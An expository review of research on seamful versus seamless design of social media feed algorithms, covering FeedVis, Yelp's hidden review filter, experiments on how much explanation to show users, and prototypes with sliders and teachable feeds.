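
### Why uncertainty might be enough

Even a willing company would struggle to explain its ranking in full, which is a reason to offer users a few hints instead. Eslami and colleagues note that by 2015 Facebook was using close to 100,000 factors to choose stories. Engineers may not understand every result themselves. In a commentary printed with the 2014 paper, Eric Baumer of Cornell University recalls that Google's app store once listed a tool for finding sex offenders as "related" to Grindr, a dating app for gay men. When the researcher Mike Ananny asked how this had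 happened, some Google engineers told him that the recommendation algorithm was so complex that even they could hardly explain such links fully.

In *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms*, Eslami and Karahalios (2019) propose adding seams that prompt people to engage actively with the algorithm, so that they come away with "some overall, but not necessarily certain, understanding". They accept that this uncertainty brings challenges as well as benefits. One likely benefit is that rough knowledge lasts longer. "Comments count for more than likes" may stay true through many rounds of retraining, while a complete list of weights could be out of date within weeks.

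People can also do well with a theory that is wrong. The 2016 paper cites Willett Kempton's 1986 study of how people think about home thermostats. Some correctly thought of the thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature. Others thought of it as a tap that lets more heat flow the further they turn it. According to Quartz, the people with the tap theory used less energy in some cases. Someone who imagines a tap has an obvious reason to turn the thermostat down at night.

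The comparison makes feeds seem slightly easier to learn about than they are. Someone with a thermostat can feel the room warm up, gets a monthly bill, and can count on the device to work the same way next winter, so they will notice if a wrong theory leads to a cold house or a large bill. People who use a feed get no bill, and they can't tell from the feed whether a friend's posts have been hidden or the friend has stopped posting.

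### When a hint supports the wrong theory

Hints might also do harm by helping people build wrong theories and making them more confident in them. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) gives some reason to worry. Its participants relied overwhelmingly on features that were easy to notice, even when the resulting theories matched the algorithm's behaviour very badly, and some were too confident in wrong theories. A seam makes one feature of the ranking easier to notice, so if an interface shows that comments matter, people may start to explain everything by comments.

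The same paper suggests that people who hold several folk theories at once may not believe all of them. When no single theory fits what they have seen, they may keep several in reserve and pick one afterwards to explain whatever happened. By contrast, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) credits the seamful design of the 2016 study with helping people generate and compare several theories. Both could be true of the same person. But someone with ten theories can explain any feed, so the number of theories a seam prompts is a poor measure of how much people have learned.

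A seam teaches people something when it shows them a result that one of their theories rules out. For example, one FeedVis participant guessed that Facebook sent out 20% of a friend's posts, perhaps chosen at random. Suppose the Friend View shows that 9 of some friend's 10 posts this week reached the feed. If each post had an independent 20% chance, the probability of nine or more getting through would be

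10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. Even someone with 900 friends, all posting at that rate, would not expect to find one such case, so in this form the Randomness Theory is finished.

The same view helps much less in choosing between the Personal Engagement and Narcissus theories. People tend to interact most with friends who resemble them, so both theories predict that these friends will be "mostly shown". To separate the two, a user would have to ignore a similar friend for a few weeks and be able to see how the feed responded.

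Some people may also stop asking questions once they see a seam. Joho the Blog's notes mention that after using FeedVis, some participants thought the missing posts were dull ones that Facebook had wisely removed. The 2018 paper reports stronger deference among users of KnowMe, a system that assessed their personalities. They readily treated its assessment as more credible than their own.

Supporters of seams can fairly reply that people without hints were wrong too, sometimes about things that mattered more to them. FeedVis corrected the belief that certain friends never posted, however participants then explained the ranking. The evidence for seams is strongest for simple facts that users can see on the screen, such as whether a friend has posted, and much weaker for theories of how the ranking works.

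### Seams as mistaken assumptions

If some hints teach people more than others, designers need a way to choose them. Ehsan and colleagues propose one, though they use the word "seam" differently. Eslami's group uses it for a hint that appears in the interface, while Ehsan and colleagues use it for a mistaken assumption, like the bank's outdated loan limit, which exists whether or not anyone displays it. FeedVis's hidden stories are seams in Eslami's sense even if Facebook's ranking worked exactly as its designers intended. A seam in Ehsan's sense would be an assumption by Facebook that anyone who likes a photo wants to see more like it, when some users like photos only to be polite.

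Their process has three steps. Designers first imagine breakdowns, considering awkward users and unusual situations as well as ideal ones. They then look for the seams behind each breakdown by pretending they want the failure and asking what they would do to cause it, a technique used in fields such as nuclear engineering. They go through six stages of the system's life, from collecting data to updates and maintenance, and describe each seam by writing what is expected next to what actually happens.

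Finally, designers choose which seams to show. A seam is worth showing if it helps users act sensibly on a recommendation, justify rejecting it, or adapt the system's output to a purpose the designers did not plan. Designers can leave the rest hidden.

A feed might break down when a woman stops seeing her brother's posts. The designers expected people to click on posts they care about, but she reads his without clicking. If a note told her that the ranking depends heavily on clicks, she could start clicking on his posts, but a note listing a hundred other signals probably wouldn't help her.

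Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, including AI researchers, data scientists, product managers and ethics specialists, in online sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average. Participants worked on a story about an automated loan refusal, which the researchers had developed with six loan officers. Participants put the seams they chose on a card that the loan officer would see, and were told to treat space on the card as scarce. Afterwards, participants discussed how the approach might apply to their own products.

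The researchers found that the process helped people to foresee harms, trace them to particular seams and see how users could benefit from knowing about them. This is encouraging evidence about how designers think, but the participants had just watched a worked example and been given sample breakdowns and seams to start from. No loan officer made real decisions with the finished cards, so we can't tell from the study whether the chosen seams would improve anyone's judgement. Also, unlike most people looking at a feed, the loan officer in the story can send a case for manual review.

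### Theories about feeds and feelings

In a 2014 commentary, Baumer suggested that researchers should also ask what people take an algorithm's results to mean. Someone who finds a friend in the "rarely shown" group might read this as a judgment of the friendship. Such meanings may matter more to people who are already anxious or depressed. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) ran seven workshops with 21 adults who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The paper describes them as diagnosed with mental illness, but self-diagnosed people could also take part.

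The workshops ran from March to July 2024, with two to four participants in each. Most participants used Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or a similar platform every day. They first arranged their experiences on a board by frequency and by how they felt about the effect on their well-being. They then designed an ideal platform, either on paper with craft supplies or on a shared online board.

Like the FeedVis participants a decade earlier, they explained their feeds with folk theories of cause and effect. Milton and colleagues argue that these theories point to a problem they call entanglement, in which people can't clearly connect what they do on a platform, how the feed then changes, and how that makes them feel. The idea builds on design researcher Don Norman's account of two gaps people face when using a device. The first is between what a person wants and the actions the device allows, and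 the second is between what the device did and what the person can understand of it. Milton and colleagues identify three types of error in each gap, with names such as "Guessing" and "Disempowering".

They trace part of the trouble to the merging of a social network and a recommendation system, which leaves users with conflicting ideas of how the platform works. The FeedVis participant who liked posts and then hid them had run into this conflict. In a social network, a like is a message to a friend, but a recommendation system treats it as a request for more posts like it.

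The workshops can't show how common entanglement is, or whether feeds caused anyone's distress, because the participants had volunteered, the researchers asked them specifically about well-being, and there was no comparison group of people without mental illness. They do add to the argument for seams by suggesting how much harm a wrong theory can do. Someone who believes the warning about 26 friends wastes only a minute on a comment, but someone who lingers over a distressing video out of worry, and then gets more of them, might come to believe a more disturbing version of the Eye of Providence Theory, in which the platform knows something about her that she does not.

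The participants' own designs mainly aimed to let people give the context and intention behind their engagement with a post, help them control how much they consumed, and give them explicit control over the feed. None of these aims was to explain the ranking, perhaps partly because people asked to design an ideal platform have little reason to ask how the current one works.

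## The case for hiding the process, or showing only part of it

Most people open a feed to look at posts, and few want to work out how it ranks them. A note beside every post explaining why it was chosen would take up space and attention, usually when the reader had no question about the post. Seamless design avoids this by hiding the process. Its defenders also argue that showing the process can demand mental effort, help people cheat the system, expose trade secrets, and make users uneasy when they see what information the system holds about them. Some of these are reasons to show nothing, while others are only reasons not to show too much.

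### Effort, cheating and trade secrets

Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) expected some people to find explanations of recommended posts extremely useful for customising the site, and others to find them boring and unnecessary. They had never used such a system, so this was a guess, but a plausible one. Langer and König (2021), writing about software for managing employees, note that opacity can make people more efficient by sparing them distracting detail. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency*, a primer from a research centre on news and technology, adds that many users lack the technical knowledge to understand an algorithm even if a company discloses how it works.

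These are good arguments against long explanations and notes that appear everywhere. They hardly count against a single line saying that software ranks the feed, or against details that appear only when someone presses a button. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) argues for showing part of the process first and the rest later. If the rest is behind a button, people who never find the button won't learn from it.

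Publishing a feed's ranking formula could harm the platform and its users by enabling cheating and exposing trade secrets. If a platform published the weight it gives to comments, sellers of dubious products could arrange to get more comments, and a competitor could copy the formula. Eslamimehdiabadi lists both worries, along with effortless use, as reasons companies keep algorithms opaque. These are strong reasons not to publish a formula, but a company can admit that it has one without giving much away. The exception is a system that has to catch cheats, because cheats can learn something just from finding out that it caught them.

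### Yelp's hidden filter

Yelp, whose users worked together to test theories about its review filter, hides the filter from the people it affects. Its software moves reviews it judges unreliable to a separate page and leaves them out of the business's rating. But when the author of such a review is logged in, she sees it among the recommended reviews. She can find out that it was moved only by logging out or using someone else's account.

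When a site hides a filtered review from everyone but its author, the people most likely to be fooled for years are honest reviewers who never think of checking. A professional faker can log out and check in less than a minute. This weakens one possible defense of the practice, which is that a paid faker who thinks his review is live has no reason to write another.

Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019), in *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms*, analysed 458 posts about Yelp's review filter that 242 users wrote on Yelp's forums between 2010 and 2017. They also interviewed 15 Yelp users. Across both groups, they counted how many people questioned or defended each aspect of the filter.

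| | Questioned it | Defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding that the filter exists | 24 | 0 |
| Having a filter at all | 33 | 32 |
| Hiding how the filter works | 19 | 4 |
| How the filter works | 60 | 23 |

The researchers chose forum pages that discussed the filter's secrecy and possible bias, so these numbers can't be treated as a poll. The zero is still significant, because plenty of people in the same discussions defended Yelp. The four who defended secrecy about how the filter works were worried about cheating. One of the filter's defenders said that publishing the factors would be like installing a security system and then "posting the PIN on the front door".

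People's views of the filter also tended to match their interests. Among the 150 users whose overall stance the researchers could classify, defending the filter correlated positively with being an "elite" member (0.59) and negatively with owning a business (−0.23). Yelp rarely filters elite members' reviews and invites them to social events with free food, while business owners can lose income when the filter hides good reviews of their businesses. Heavy users were also more likely to defend the filter, perhaps because they understood it better, though the correlations can't show that.

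For the interviews, the team built ReVeal, a tool that put a grey background behind a user's filtered reviews on her profile page. Nine of the 15 participants had at least one filtered review. Only three of the 15 had known that Yelp filtered reviews.

After seeing the filter at work, six participants said they would write future reviews with the algorithm in mind, and seven said they would use Yelp less or leave. The two groups overlap, because the researchers attribute these reactions to the 12 participants who had been unaware of the filter, and one participant is quoted in both groups. The researchers did not check whether people did what they said they would. Their sample was smaller than they had wanted because Yelp told them to stop recruiting through its message system after they had contacted 134 users.

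A company could reasonably respond to this result by keeping its filter hidden. But the reviewers also had good reason to leave, since they had learned that almost nobody would see the reviews they spent time writing. One asked why anyone would bother if the review was "just going to be grayed out". Eslami and colleagues suggest that a site that discloses its filter should also explain why it needs one, which might persuade some of these reviewers to stay.

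### Is writing for the algorithm cheating?

The participants who planned to write for the filter said they would add photos, more detail and more words. Nobody had told them that these things mattered; they inferred it from comparing filtered and unfiltered reviews during the interview. So even a seam that discloses nothing about the formula gives people ideas about how to get past the filter.

Whether that does harm depends on whether the changes improve reviews. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* uses a mathematical model to compare a firm that discloses its algorithm with one that hides it, when the people being judged adapt to what they know. The firm gains from disclosure under a broad set of conditions, and in some cases the algorithm's predictions also become more accurate.

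An invented example makes this less surprising. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews are honest and 20 are fake, and a filter publishes only those with a photo. At first, half of the honest reviewers and a tenth of the fakers add one. The filter publishes 40 honest reviews and 2 fakes, and blocks 18 fakes, so it makes 40 + 18 = 58 correct decisions. The site then reveals the rule, and 90% of honest reviewers and half of the fakers add a photo. Now the filter publishes 72 honest reviews and blocks 10 fakes, which makes 82 correct decisions. But readers see more fakes than before, 10 out of 82 published reviews compared with 2 out of 42. If fakers added photos as often as honest reviewers, a photo would no longer help to tell them apart.

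The model also implies that users are not always better off when a firm discloses its algorithm. In the example, an additional 32 honest reviewers take the trouble to add a photo, and the filter still blocks the 8 honest reviewers who don't.

*From Opacity to Transparency* reports some experimental evidence on the same worry, that people will use what they learn about an algorithm to cheat. In its eight studies of job interviews, candidates felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively to an algorithm than to a human evaluator. Making the algorithm transparent brought stress and deception back close to the level with a human. Spammers are in a different position, because they can open a hundred accounts and keep trying, while a job candidate usually gets one interview under her own name.

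### How much explanation is too much

The best-known experiment on how much detail to show users grew out of a dispute over homework grades in a large university class. Some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others, and students complained. The instructor announced a statistical adjustment to make the grades fair, which calmed the students. They became upset again when the instructor published the original and adjusted grades.

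In the 2016 paper *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec tested this in an experiment in an online course where students graded each other's essays. The 103 learners in the analysis had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec knew what grades they expected. Each was randomly assigned to receive one of three amounts of information with their grade. The first group (39 people) saw one sentence giving the grade. The second (34) also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for their graders' bias and accuracy. The third (30) read the same explanation and saw each grader's raw grade and how the procedure had changed it.

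Everyone then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. A learner counted as disappointed if the grade she gave her own essay was more than two points above the one she received.

| What learners saw | Disappointed | Not disappointed |
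|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system as much as the others did when they saw only the explanation, but about a point less when they saw no explanation or saw the raw grades as well. Kizilcec concluded that an interface should offer "not too little and not too much" transparency.

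Later papers tend to state this result too broadly. *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising* (Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues, 2018) cites it as showing that both too much and too little information reduced students' trust. But the amount of information had no detectable effect on students as a whole. The pattern appeared only among disappointed students, and judging from the reported statistics, there were only about 20 of them in the first group and 15 in the third.

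It is also unclear whether too much information lowered the third group's trust. They rated their understanding lower than the second group did, which fits the idea that the extra figures confused them. But Kizilcec suggests that the raw grades may instead have drawn their attention back to an outcome they thought unfair. The explanation had presented the adjustment favorably, as a correction for harsh graders. Unlike the second group, learners in the third group could then see when their graders disagreed widely, which gave them a reason to doubt the system. If Kizilcec's suggestion is right, the second group trusted the system more partly because they had not seen the raw grades.

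Springer and Whittaker, in *What Are You Hiding?*, found a related pattern with a system that guessed people's emotions from their writing. Showing how it worked made it seem less accurate to people whose expectations it had met, but limited the loss of perceived accuracy among people whose expectations it had violated. Satisfied learners in Kizilcec's study also reported less trust with the explanation (3.70) than without it (4.18), though that difference may be due to chance. Both studies suggest offering an explanation when a result surprises someone, which is roughly what Kizilcec recommends. On a feed, that might mean a "why am I seeing this?" button instead of a label on every post.

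Other work supports giving more detail. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people trusted a system most when its explanations were both accurate and complete. They also preferred concrete facts about which features had mattered to an account of the procedure, whereas Kizilcec's learners were reassured by an account of the procedure. The right amount of detail probably varies between systems.

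### Explaining the News Feed in words

An essay grade is a single decision that matters a lot to the person who gets it, while a feed makes hundreds of small choices a day. In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) describe an online experiment that tested four kinds of explanation of Facebook's News Feed, labelled What, How, Why and Objective. All four made participants more aware of how the feed works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They helped less with judging whether the feed's output was correct or its behaviour sensible and consistent. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, these explanations may even have lowered people's ratings of the feed's correctness, fairness and responsiveness to controls.

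That makes sense, because an explanation in words gives people nothing to check the output against. Someone who reads that Facebook favours posts from close friends still can't tell whether it has left out their sister's posts. FeedVis had the opposite limitation, since it showed the missing posts without explaining why they were missing. *The Ranking Effect* suggests another reason News Feed explanations have limited benefits: they are too generic or have too little to do with the individual user.

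In her dissertation, Eslamimehdiabadi compared different levels of explanation for a review filter's decisions. More explanation made a decision easier to understand, but it did not change whether people agreed with it. This would disappoint a company that hoped to win over its critics by explaining more, but it is fairly good for users. If explanations made people agree with good and bad decisions alike, companies could use them to persuade users, who would be right to be wary of them.

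### "I don't want to know that they know"

Of the reasons for hiding the process, only unease can apply even to a short, accurate seam, if the seam reveals something personal. Eslami and colleagues studied this unease in targeted advertising, where companies already offered explanations. They recruited 32 Facebook users around San Francisco, using quotas to balance the group by age, gender, education, ethnicity and income. In sessions of one and a half to three hours, participants looked at their own ads and the attached explanations, then at the interests Facebook had inferred about them, and finally at the screen on which advertisers choose their audience. They also wrote their own explanations before and after seeing the advertisers' screen.

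Only five of the 32 participants had known that ad explanations existed, so a seam behind a small icon goes largely unnoticed. Twenty were confused by vague explanations, such as one that mentioned only "browsing activity", and 22 preferred explanations that named specific facts, such as a website they had visited and their age range. But few wanted every detail. When an explanation gave their age range, location and an interest in personal finance, participants did not ask which pages had led Facebook to infer that interest.

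Six participants deliberately left information out of the explanations they wrote. One man aimed an imaginary ad at people like himself, who were young, liked music, had a certain income and rented their homes. His explanation mentioned only youth and music, because he did not want an advertiser to repeat the other two facts to him. Another participant said, "I don't want to know that they know that information."

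This is the best evidence for leaving some things unsaid, because these people knew what the advertiser knew and preferred not to have it brought up. But vague explanations still made some people uneasy. Seven participants found them creepy, compared with four who said so of explanations that named the exact products they had looked at. The numbers are too small to rank the two, but some participants said vague explanations led them to believe something worse, such as that advertisers were reading their email.

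Seeing more could also calm people down. Twelve participants began by believing strongly in the algorithm's powers ("their robots know me", said one). After going through the interests Facebook had inferred about them, 26 of the 32 participants thought the algorithm was less perceptive than they had before. Facebook had listed kayaking as an interest for one of them, apparently because he used Kayak, a travel website. The researchers report that fear of the algorithm often subsided once people saw it make mistakes, although they did not check whether the change lasted beyond the session.

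Before that point, however, 23 participants had tried to justify wrong inferences. One decided that the system had inferred an interest in Minneapolis because he liked Prince, a musician from the area. Seven blamed themselves for giving the algorithm poor data. People may accept a single wrong inference, and it takes many to make them doubt the system.

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found a more serious version of this problem. When they showed people fundamentally wrong algorithmic scores of themselves, the people's behaviour moved towards the scores. Something similar could happen if a feed showed a user that it had classified her as uninterested in politics. This is a reason for caution about showing inferences. It applies equally to short labels and long reports, but not to a notice that posts are missing.

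People's comfort with an explanation is a poor guide to its honesty. Participants in the advertising study enjoyed inferences that were wrong but flattering. For example, a 30-year-old woman whom Facebook had labelled a baby boomer took it as a sign of maturity. Eslami and colleagues warn that a satisfying explanation "might be misleading or even completely false", and that interviews with users can't detect this. Outside researchers can detect it by buying ads themselves, so that they know exactly whom they targeted, and comparing this with the platform's explanations. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes such a test, in which Facebook's explanations were frequently incomplete and sometimes misleading.

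### Who picks the seams

Supporters of seamful design can accept most of these arguments, because they never asked designers to show everything. FeedVis revealed no weights and very little that a spammer could exploit, yet it corrected people's beliefs about their friends. A designer can show users that a filter exists and what it did to their own posts or feed, while keeping the formula secret. The Yelp discussions suggest that many people would find this fair.

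Advocates of disclosure answer that unease may be a correct reaction. Someone who dislikes learning that an advertiser targets her by income has learned something true about the advertiser. Hiding the explanation would spare her the unease but wouldn't stop the targeting. Kizilcec's disappointed learners were also reacting correctly if the raw grades really were inconsistent. Unease is mistaken only when it comes from a false belief, like the one about email, and then a more specific explanation is more likely to help than hiding the process.

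This answer is weaker on a large platform, where the company chooses which seams to show. *Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogued 210 cues (labels, menus and notices that refer to ranking, advertising or moderation) on six platforms. The cues made decisions easier to read about but rarely let users check or contest them, and ranking was the worst area. The arguments about cheating and trade secrets can't fully explain this, because they give a company a reason to withhold its ranking weights but much less reason to keep a user from checking which of her friends' posts it left out.

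Researchers do not seem to have repeated the Kizilcec or Rader experiments directly in 2025 or 2026. *Bonsai* (2025), which describes a tool for building one's own feed, repeats the earlier warning that transparency can overwhelm users, encourage misplaced trust or help people game the system. The most useful new evidence is about which rankings people can understand.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, 1,250 people each saw political posts in an order produced by one of 25 ranking algorithms, with no explanation. They then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm met three conditions: it used a concept they already knew, it used only one concept, and it applied the concept as they would have. If an algorithm failed any of these, people did little better than chance. Some algorithms based on large language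 models were easy to predict, while some that only counted words were not.

The mental-effort argument assumes that a complicated ranker needs a complicated explanation. These results suggest that a ranker built around one familiar idea, such as whether a post is about politics, might need almost no explanation, however complex its software. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) also linked the effect of transparency on people's use of advice to the complexity of the algorithm giving it. An ordinary feed combines dozens of predictions, and people may be unable to anticipate what it will show even after reading a good explanation. A platform that wanted users to understand such a feed might have to change the ranking itself.

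## The case that showing needs control: disclosure joined to action

FeedVis showed people which posts Facebook had left out but gave them no way to get those posts into their feed. Some researchers see this as a weakness of any disclosure that comes without control. They argue that people who learn how a feed works but can't change it may end up frustrated, and that people learn more by changing something and seeing what happens. They therefore favour interactive transparency, which shows people something about a system and gives them a way to act on it.

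Research on moderation, where software flags harmful posts, gives the idea some support. In an online experiment reported in *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) showed 676 people how a system had classified posts involving hate speech or suicidal thoughts. One version disclosed nothing about the process, one disclosed something, and one also let people give feedback. Letting people give feedback raised their trust by increasing their sense of agency. Participants who added their own terms to the AI's list of words trusted it as much as a human editor, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*. But people can trust a system more without understanding it any better, and Molina says in the same article that helping people understand AI is a task for future work.

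### Why acting might teach more than reading

Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* that even a "glass-box" algorithm, whose workings anyone can see, may leave users with less agency. A long explanation can overwhelm them, and someone who understands the ranking perfectly may still have no control over it.

Adjusting a feed can also give people better evidence of how it works, if the feed responds quickly. The user who hid horoscopes on Monday had to wait until Friday to judge the result. If she moves a slider and the same posts change places within a second, the slider is almost certainly the cause, and she can check by moving it back.

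A platform may learn more from a slider than from watching what people do. In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown imagines someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. The system records the same twelve seconds whether the viewer enjoys such videos, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or stopped because his spouse had started talking to him.

### One slider and three posts

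An invented example shows how a control and a disclosure can work together. A feed ranks three candidate posts by how well each matches the user's searches, how much it resembles posts she has interacted with, and how much her friends have engaged with it.

| Post | Search | Interaction | Friends | Score with all weights at 1 | Score with friends weight at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
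| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

With all weights at 1, the order is B, A, C. The user then doubles the friends weight, which raises C's score to 0.1 + 0.3 + (2 × 0.7) = 1.8 and changes the order to C, B, A. A's score also rises slightly, but A falls to last because the other posts gain more.

A mark on each post shows how much of its score came from each signal, so when C moves to the top, the user can see why. Friends accounted for 0.7 ÷ 1.1 = 64% of C's score before the change and account for 1.4 ÷ 1.8 = 78% after it.

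The mark is especially useful when the order stays the same. If she had raised the friends weight only to 1.1, the order would still have been B, A, C, and she might have thought the slider did nothing. But the friends share of C's score would have risen from 64% to 66%. C overtakes A only when the weight passes about 1.17, and overtakes B only when it passes 1.5.

These shares are exact because each signal adds a separate amount to the score, but in a learned ranker they can only be estimates. Suppose a model has learned to multiply two signals, so that a post scores well only if it matches the user's searches and her friends have engaged with it. A post with 0.6 for search and 0.5 for friends scores 0.30, and it would score 0 if either signal were 0. An engineer could credit the whole score to search, all of it to friends, or half to each, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

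Signals also overlap. Someone who searches for hiking boots probably watches hiking videos too. Turning her search slider to zero might barely change her feed, because the model can predict the same interest from what she watches.

A real ranking formula may not have a weight for the slider to change. Brown reproduces a simplified formula that adds the predicted chance of a like, 3 times the predicted chance of a comment, 10 times that of a share, and several other terms. Search history isn't one of the terms because it would affect the score only through the predictions. To offer a search slider, the platform would have to change what goes into those predictions or add a new term. The percentage on the mark would then come from a second calculation with its own assumptions, whereas the user could see the new order of the posts directly.

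### A mock-up with sliders

In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that works much like this example. They call it a "provotype", or provocative prototype, because they built it to start discussion rather than as a product to refine. It looked like TikTok on a desktop screen, and people could scroll through posts, drag sliders and press buttons.

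| Feature | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Data Type Weighting | Sliders for how much the system relies on demographics, search history, interactions, stated interests and social connections |
| Data Usage % Indicator | A coloured icon on each post for its main data source, with an approximate percentage when the user hovers over it |
| Data Aging | A choice between relying on recent and long-term behaviour |
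| Data Diary | A log of how the user's actions have changed the recommendations |
| Adventure | A slider for the proportion of random posts |
| Disruption | A setting for how often posts challenge the user's usual interests or beliefs, from never to every post |
| Personal Modes | Bundles of settings for different moods or tasks, with a switch on the feed |

The sliders and the icon form the loop. Wu and colleagues expected a user who turned up the interactions slider to see more green icons, which mark interactions, in her feed. They left out a full breakdown of sources to avoid overloading people, but this makes some changes harder to see. In the three-post example, doubling the friends weight doesn't change any post's main source, so no icon would change colour. The user would only see the post with the friends icon move from the bottom to the top.

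Nineteen people tried the mock-up in 75-minute video sessions. Beforehand, they rated the recommendation systems they already used on a five-point scale, including on whether the systems made clear why they recommended something and let users influence it. Afterward, they answered similar questions about the mock-up. Perceived transparency averaged 2.95 for the existing systems and 4.63 for the mock-up, and perceived control averaged 2.77 and 4.51. The reported test statistics imply that all 19 rated the mock-up higher on transparency, and that 18 rated it higher on control while one rated the two equally.

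However, the prototype did not run, so moving a slider had no effect on a real ranking. Participants were comparing apps whose irritations they knew from daily use with a set of screens whose faults they had no chance to discover. Their control ratings can therefore measure only how much influence they expected to have. The scores are good evidence that these people liked the idea, but not that the sliders would work or that anyone would understand a feed better after using them.

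The sample also favoured the design, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose people familiar with recommendation systems, who would find it easier to discuss speculative features. Participants were 28 years old on average. Twelve were students, and most of the rest worked in technology, research or design. People with less experience might find five data sliders confusing.

The interviews provide more evidence on whether disclosure needs control. The Data Diary came closest to disclosure alone, because participants could read the log but not edit it. Five found it particularly informative, and five felt watched or wary. Five also complained that they could do nothing with it and asked for options such as deleting entries. One participant said that disclosures people can't edit "may amplify the sense of surveillance".

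Wu and colleagues conclude that transparency should be "interactive" and not just "declarative", their word for a system that only tells people how it works. But participants agreed that knowing nothing was the worst situation. One said of seeing the data, "even if it is scary, I'd rather not be in the dark." On this evidence, disclosure without control can frustrate people and still be better than no disclosure.

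When the researchers asked participants which single feature they would keep, seven chose Adventure and seven chose Personal Modes. Both features mainly change the feed and explain little about it, so these participants may have valued control more than disclosure.

Two participants said that knowing the options existed made them trust the platform more, even if they never used the options or weren't sure what they did. A control that did nothing could earn that kind of trust. Another participant said that having so many options made her think less about whether companies were selling her data and more about how to adjust her feed.

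### Sliders that changed a feed

People have used working sliders on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers whose main feeds are chronological. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 21 Mastodon users in *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*. They interviewed eleven, eight of whom liked chronological order because it was transparent, then built a tool called Braids.social and tried it with the other ten.

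Braids.social combined posts from accounts and hashtags the user followed, posts from the user's own server, and posts trending across the wider network. Users set a slider for each source, from "None" to "High Priority", and could also choose particular accounts to favour. Every post had a badge showing its source, and the feed updated as soon as a user changed a setting.

All ten participants said the badges helped them see where posts came from and check that the sliders had worked. One liked the immediate response because a change in other systems might take effect later or never. Another had asked for almost all trending posts and was puzzled to see several in a row from followed accounts. The tool mixed its sources at random, so the first few posts did not always match the settings. Further down the feed, the participant found mostly trending posts and was satisfied.

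The badges were less helpful for learning what the slider positions meant. Liu and colleagues asked participants to get twice as many posts from one account as trending posts. Seven set the sliders to high and low, and three set them to high and medium. Unless both combinations produce the same ratio, at least one group missed the exact two-to-one target. So participants understood which way to move the sliders, but not how much difference each step made.

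Braids.social could give such clear feedback because it followed simple rules. A "Trending post" badge shows where the tool found the post, which is a fact, whereas a percentage from a learned ranker would be an estimate. The badge still simplifies slightly because it shows only the first source in which the tool found the post, so a trending post from a followed account gets one badge even though it belongs to two sources.

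Liu and colleagues write in the published abstract that seamful design can increase people's "trust in algorithmic curation". An earlier draft used the word "acceptance", which fits the evidence better because the researchers did not measure trust before and after, and nobody used a version without badges for comparison. The participants came from a network whose users tend to care more than most about algorithmic transparency. Their comfort with Braids.social is more striking for that reason, but they are also a poor guide to how people on Instagram would react. When free to choose, nine of the ten gave top priority to the accounts and hashtags they already followed, so most kept fairly close to the feed they knew.

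### Feeds that users teach

Sliders let people adjust only what a designer has anticipated. Feng and colleagues studied what people might want to tell a feed in their own terms. They recruited 24 people, six each from Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter, who supplied screenshots of the first ten posts in their feeds. Participants arranged the posts into an ideal feed and gave at least one reason for each post's position. Each reason included a feature of the post, such as its author, and why that feature mattered, such as knowing the author in person.

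The 411 reasons were often more complicated than a like or a "not interested" can express. One Instagram user who was shown an offensive picture wanted no more pictures like it but did not want to mute the person who had posted it. Another participant enjoyed some of the posts Instagram suggested but would still have placed them last because the participant had never chosen to see them. Feng and colleagues call what this participant wanted self-causality, which means making a choice and seeing it reflected in the result. This example suggests that control can matter even when it doesn't bring people more enjoyable posts.

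The researchers based their designs on interactive machine teaching, a method that lets people without technical training teach a model. The person plans what to teach and chooses examples, explains what matters in them, then reviews the model's guesses and corrects its mistakes. An ordinary feed gives people only crude ways to explain what matters to them, such as the like button, and hardly any way to review what the system has learned.

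In one of their three designs, liking a post opens it into its parts (author, text, images, hashtags and topics), each with a plus and a minus button. The FeedVis participant who liked a friend's posts and then hid them could have pressed plus for the friend and minus for the topic. A second design stores these choices in folders, which can become separate feeds. An "Explain" button on a recommended post then shows which parts of the post the system predicts the user will like, and she can untick any that are wrong. This is a particularly direct form of interactive transparency because the user can correct the prediction within the explanation itself. The third design stops the feed after a set number of posts and prompts the user to type what she wants changed.

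Feng and colleagues did not test these designs with users. Many of their participants were happy to let an algorithm entertain them when they were tired or had a few minutes to fill, so the team made the teaching tools easy to ignore. As a result, many users might never open them.

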